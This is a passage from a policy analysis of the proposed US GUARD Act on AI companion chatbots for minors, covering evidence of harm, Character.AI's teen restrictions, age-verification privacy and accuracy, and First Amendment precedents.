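Lawsuits and testimony have driven the case for a ban. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* explains that the suits typically accuse companies of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. These are allegations until a court decides them. A family that wins will have shown that a chatbot harmed one child, which is enough to justify damages and perhaps a criminal law against the same conduct. It would not show how many of the children who use companions are harmed. To find that out, researchers would need to know how many children use them and how many of those harmed would have been in trouble anyway.

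More than half of the children in Kim and colleagues' survey had used a companion app. If the national figure is anywhere near that, a ban would take away apps that a large share of American teenagers have used. But the researchers recruited a small sample online, so the figure is only a rough guide.

In the same survey, anxious children tended to prefer the friendly chatbot. That could be because companions attract children who are already struggling, or because companions make children more anxious. A ban would remove a cause of the trouble if companions are making children anxious, but if they mainly attract troubled children, it may take away a comfort without solving their problems. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations, and neither can Reddit posts, which come only from people who chose to post.

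Tests in which adults pose as 13-year-olds can prove that a product will flirt with a child or discuss methods of self-harm, and one clear result is enough to show that a safeguard has failed. But because the testers steer the conversation, the results do not measure how often real children get such replies.

Better evidence would come from following the same children for years, or from comparing children who lose access to companions with similar children who keep it. The KIDS Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, covering benefits as well as risks. The CHATBOT Act would have the National Science Foundation study companionship, flattery and the design of chatbots. Its April text allows two years for the study but requires the findings after one, presumably a drafting error. The GUARD Act would change the most for minors but orders no research. Once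 it took effect, researchers could study companion use only among American minors who had got around the ban.

### Character.AI's own ban

Character.AI has already tried something close to the ban. On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley filed his bill, the company announced that it would end "open-ended" chats between under-18s and its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change took effect by 25 November. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

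Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors but doubted that the company could tell who was under 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged that some teenagers might move to services that still allowed it, such as OpenAI's. He said in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* that he hoped to win them back with games, short videos and storytelling.

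The restriction weakens the possible objection that companies would not have enough time to comply with the bill. Character.AI, whose main business was companion chat, gave itself less than four weeks to shut minors out, while the GUARD Act would allow 180 days. The Tech Oversight Project also notes that the bill would require what Character.AI is already doing. But a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it wants, and the policy does not bind its competitors.

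The episode is much less informative about whether a ban helps children, since the public accounts of what followed are anecdotal. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes self-described teenagers on Reddit, one of whom was furious but also glad that "my addiction might be over finally". In 2026, 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described users angry about age checks, advertisements and blander characters, and attributed these changes to both the economics of AI apps and regulation.

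None of this shows whether the teenagers who left felt better, spent more time with friends or switched to another app. A federal ban would close rival companion apps to minors, at least those that obeyed it, but general assistants would remain available unless courts counted them as companions. A teenager who lost a Character.AI character could still confide in a general assistant, as Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT.

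## Age checks, privacy and free speech

To keep minors away from AI companions, companies would have to check adults' ages too. Under the amended version, anyone who wants to use a companion must open an account and be verified as an adult. Existing companion accounts would be frozen on the day the Act takes effect, and their owners must pass the same check to get them back. Companies must class each user as an adult or a minor, and repeat the check "periodically". The bill sets no interval, so one company might repeat it every six months and another every five years. The bill also provides no appeal for adults who fail the check.

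### What counts as proof of age

Under the U.S. Senate print, a user can prove their age by showing the company a government ID or another form of identification backed by authentic documents. The company can also rely on age information from the user's account with a bank or card issuer, an app store, or the maker of their device's operating system, if that information comes from an ID the user once submitted. The print also allows "any other commercially reasonable method" of determining that someone is an adult. The bill does not mention software that estimates age from a selfie, but such software could qualify if it gives "reasonable certainty".

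A company may not rely solely on a ticked box or a typed birth date to verify a user's age. It also may not treat a user as an adult just because they share a device or internet connection with a known adult, which would let in many children who live with their parents.

| | Introduced version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
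| Methods the bill names | Government ID, or another method that works "reliably and accurately" | The five categories above, with "reasonable certainty" |
| If a company uses several methods | Every user must go through all of them | No rule that every user must go through all of them |
| Outside firms that run the checks | Allowed, but the chatbot company stays liable | The same, but the data rules also bind these firms, and firms tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea may not do the work |

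The first row shows the biggest change, and much of the commentary still describes the older rule. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects to identity checks on every American chatbot user. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, made the same objection in an article by the reporter Miranda Nazzaro. Both describe the bill correctly as introduced. The committee added to the confusion by leaving the bill's official title as "To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures".

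The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* correctly reports that the age checks would apply only to AI companions, but wrongly says that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to one.

### Would general assistants check ages anyway?

Because the bill's two crimes cover every chatbot, companies might add age checks even to general assistants. The text does not require those checks, and this prediction is an inference from the companies' incentives.

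Most of the pressure to check ages would come from the crime concerning sexual content, because it forbids companies to give minors some material that they may lawfully give adults. A company that offers erotic chat has to know which users are adults, but one that blocks it for everyone does not. The crime concerning suicide and violence creates less pressure, because no responsible company wants its chatbot urging adults to kill themselves either, so the sensible precaution is the same at every age.

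The maker of a popular assistant could hardly defend itself by claiming not to know that minors use it. In Kim and colleagues' survey, nine in ten of the 11- to 15-year-olds had used ChatGPT. Companies may prefer estimating ages to demanding documents, and OpenAI has already begun building models that predict how old its users are. Estimating ages might help a company show a jury that it was not reckless, but it would not guarantee protection, because the bill contains no defence for companies that check ages.

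### The privacy objections

EFF warns that hackers target firms that hold identity documents and face scans, and have repeatedly breached them. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the Judiciary Committee that the bill would create a "honeypot" of personal data. It added that security experts had hacked the European Union's new age-check app in two minutes. NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots*, published on the day of the committee vote, cited a warning about identity checks from more than 430 privacy and security experts. The Miami Herald reported that Padilla also had reservations about "potential privacy and security risks" in the bill's age checks.

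In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer service contractor and might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. EFF complains that the GUARD Act has no appeal process. An appeal would help adults whom a face scan wrongly rejects, but it would probably also require them to upload ID documents that could be stolen in a similar breach.

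The bill lets companies collect only the minimum data needed and requires them to encrypt it in transit. They may not share or sell it, or keep it longer than "reasonably necessary". These limits contradict NetChoice's claim that platforms would store the data "long-term", and nothing in the bill sends it to the "government bureaucrats" mentioned in the association's letter. NetChoice also worries about children's documents, but a 15-year-old would gain nothing by uploading one, since proof of her age would bar her from AI companions. A child who tried to pass a face scan would still hand over an image of her face.

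The weak point is the retention rule, which lets a company keep the data for as long as it reasonably needs to "maintain compliance with this Act". A company that faces penalties of up to $250,000 will want to keep evidence of its checks. EFF points out that repeated checks also mean companies must either store the data or collect it again. Nebraska's social media law forbids companies to keep any identifying information after a check. Congress could copy that rule and let companies keep only a note that the user is an adult.

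Age checks could also threaten users' anonymity, even if no data is stolen. EFF argues that any age-verification system must record who the user is, so a company could link every conversation to a real name. That claim is too broad, because an app store could tell a companion company that an account holder is an adult without passing on a name, but the bill does not require this method. Its data rules also protect only the age-check data, and a user's conversations with a companion may be far more sensitive than a driving licence.

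John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, asks in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) whether someone in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if she had to identify herself first. Coleman wrote a week after the committee vote but cited the older $100,000 penalty. Under the amended version, she could ask a general assistant without an age check, but if she confided in it every night, it might count as a companion.

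In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), Joel Thayer doubts that anonymity matters much here. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, he argues that courts protect anonymous speakers mainly from retaliation and ostracism, and that a person talking to a machine risks neither. His argument overlooks the people who might read the conversation later, such as a hacker, a company employee or a spouse's divorce lawyer.

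Some adults could not pass a document check. EFF notes that millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank. It also objects that the amended version's methods still depend on a user's real-world identity. The four document-based methods do, but the fifth category leaves room for a face scan that involves no name. Companies would not have to offer that scan, so an adult without documents could lose access to AI companions. The introduced version could have cut off their access to all chatbots, not just companions.

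### How well age checks work near 18

The more private age checks tend to be less accurate. ITIF says ID checks are more accurate but worse for privacy and free speech, and that young people can easily get around many other methods. Ambrose counts age verification among the ineffective social media policies that legislators are now copying for chatbots, though neither source gives an error rate.

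In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an evaluation of software that estimates people's ages from photos. On a set of visa photos, the best program was wrong by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Newer programs may do better, and averages across all ages do not show how often 17-year-olds pass as adults. But an average error of that size is a serious problem when the law depends on whether someone has turned 18.

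As a rough calculation, suppose that a program's estimates are off by an average of 3.1 years at every age and that its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. If it passed everyone who looked 18 or older, about 45% of people aged 17 and a half would get through. If a company instead passed only people who looked at least 25 and asked the rest for ID, about 3% of 17-and-a-half-year-olds would get through on the scan, but roughly three-quarters of adults aged 22 and a half would have to show ID.

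Only the amended version allows that two-stage check, since the introduced version would have made every user go through both stages. Under the two-stage check, most older adults would not have to show documents, and most of the loss of privacy would fall on people in their late teens and early twenties. Document checks can also fail, because a teenager can borrow a parent's card or use a companion on an account that a parent has already verified.

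The bill allows for some of these mistakes. The ban applies when a company's age check "determines that an individual is a minor", so a company that uses a reasonable process and wrongly passes a 17-year-old has probably not violated the ban. This is fair to companies, which cannot check ages perfectly, but it means that some minors would get through even if every company complied.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

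The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Most of the constitutional case against the ban fails if a companion's replies are not speech. FIRE accepts that a machine has no rights, but argues that the First Amendment protects the developers who design a chatbot and the users who write to it. Thayer considers the claim to protection much weaker. He likens a chatbot to an interactive search engine and argues that it is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary is. The diary comparison is awkward for his argument, because a law against children keeping diaries would plainly violate the First Amendment.

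Thayer relies partly on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The ruling gives the bill's supporters limited help. Conway was deciding only whether the case could go forward, she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

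FIRE urged a prompt review of the ruling, warning that uncertainty would discourage expression. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026. Garcia's was among them, so a higher court is now unlikely to review the ruling in that case.

Congress could restrict some chatbot output even if it is speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, makes this point in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, noting that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Her argument supports the two crimes the bill would create better than it supports the ban, because the ban would also keep minors from companions that never mention suicide or sex.

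### Does the bill restrict speech by its content?

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it has to. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and often win under intermediate scrutiny.

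ITIF argues that the GUARD Act is not content-neutral, and NetChoice objected that liability under the introduced version would depend on a chatbot's tone, style and perceived emotional connection. The amended definition strengthens their case because a chatbot can become a companion by producing responses "suggesting affection or attachment", and a judge would have to read the responses to decide. Supporters could reasonably answer that the bill regulates a product's function of simulating a relationship and leaves companions free to discuss any subject or opinion with adults, but the amended wording makes that argument harder to win.

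Before the amended version appeared, Thayer wrote that a rule covering all chatbots would likely count as content-neutral, and he urged legislators to avoid content-based restrictions. The committee then limited the age checks to companions. This spared most adults from the checks, but it tied the checks to a definition that depends on what a chatbot expresses, which makes them harder to defend as content-neutral.

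The bill's findings seem to have been written with strict scrutiny in mind, since they state that protecting children from companions "is a compelling governmental interest". A court would probably agree that protecting children is compelling. It would then ask whether a milder law could achieve that goal, and challengers could point to the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental consent and supervision.

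### What the Supreme Court's cases suggest

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the critics' best precedent. California had barred shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2, holding that minors have First Amendment rights and that the state had not shown that the games caused harm, since its studies found correlations at best. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because they are interactive. The California law let parents buy the games for their children, whereas the GUARD Act gives parents no say.

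Existing research on companions would face the same objection about causation. Even so, *Brown* may not decide the matter. A game's makers write its story in advance for all players, while a companion generates replies for one child and can bring up her troubles every night. A court might consider that difference important, especially if Congress could show better evidence of harm than California did.

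Supporters rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see such material and the law burdened adults only incidentally. Thayer reads the decision broadly, arguing that if the government may keep minors from a product, it may also use the ordinary means of doing so, such as ID checks for alcohol sales. NetChoice says the ruling is narrow and applies only to pornography.

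On either reading, the government must first establish that it may keep minors away from what it is restricting. *Paxton* would help to defend age checks for sexual role-play. It is much less useful for a companion that helps a lonely 16-year-old practise conversation, because nobody has shown that such conversations are unprotected speech. Thayer acknowledges this gap and suggests filling it with the government's power to protect child consumers from unfair or deceptive practices. The Supreme Court has not yet accepted that theory for chatbots.

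### Recent rulings on social media

Lower courts have disagreed about age checks on social media, the closest parallel so far. On 27 June, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska blocked a state law's requirements for age checks and parental consent, four days before they were to take effect (*NetChoice v. Hilgers*, 2026). The judge found them content-based and too broad to survive strict scrutiny, but he let the state enforce rules giving parents tools to see their children's posts and messages. Law360's *Judge* (2026) reported that a Virginia judge had blocked another law in February, finding that its age checks burdened adults' access to protected speech as well as minors'.

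Federal judges permanently barred Arkansas and Louisiana from enforcing similar laws against at least some companies, and both states have appealed. A judge in Tennessee refused to block that state's law. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent while a lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025), but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional. NetChoice's prediction that courts would "swiftly" strike down an AI ban for minors is therefore too confident, though its record in the trial courts is good.

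All these laws cover services where people talk to one another, so a court could treat AI companions differently. The Nebraska decision also shows how much the GUARD Act's vague definition could matter in court. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a challenger who wants a judge to block a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. The judge must first work out what the law covers. The bill has a fair chance of surviving if "AI companion" means mainly sexual and romantic characters, but the challengers' case is much stronger if the term includes tutors and general assistants.

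The disclosure rules raise a smaller problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Coleman objects to the required messages on this ground, and a judge in Colorado blocked a law that would have made social media companies tell minors about health effects. A statement that a chatbot is an AI is easier to defend because nobody disputes it. The notice that a chatbot "does not provide" medical or psychological services could be harder to defend if a company lawfully offered such a service.

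The bill's criminal provisions are easier to defend on free-speech grounds than its ban. Coleman objects to the words "encourage" and "promote", but the committee removed them, and the remaining verbs, "solicits, induces, or coerces", are closer to conduct that governments already punish. The amended version also adds a severability clause, under which the rest of the Act is meant to stand if courts strike down one part. Companies could therefore escape the ban and the age checks but still be subject to the criminal provisions and the disclosure rules.

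### What civil liberties groups propose instead

EFF agrees that some chatbots have behaved in troubling ways with vulnerable users. It wants targeted enforcement against the companies responsible, along with privacy laws that protect everyone. Its lobbyist Maddie Daly told the Miami Herald that the underlying harm comes from companies collecting people's data, selling it and using it to target children with advertisements. FIRE likewise wants laws aimed at illegal conduct. No statement on the bill was found from the American Civil Liberties Union or the Center for Democracy and Technology, which often take part in such disputes.

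Kentucky's attorney general was the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, alleging that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. Such suits require no age checks and burden only the defendant, but they usually come after children have suffered harm.

A privacy law would limit what companies could do with the personal information teenagers share with chatbots, and might make it less profitable to keep them talking. It would not have addressed Matthew Raine's complaint, which was about what ChatGPT told his son. Such a law is also not close to passing. As of May, a group of House Republicans had published a framework for one, but it had no Senate counterpart and no hearing date.
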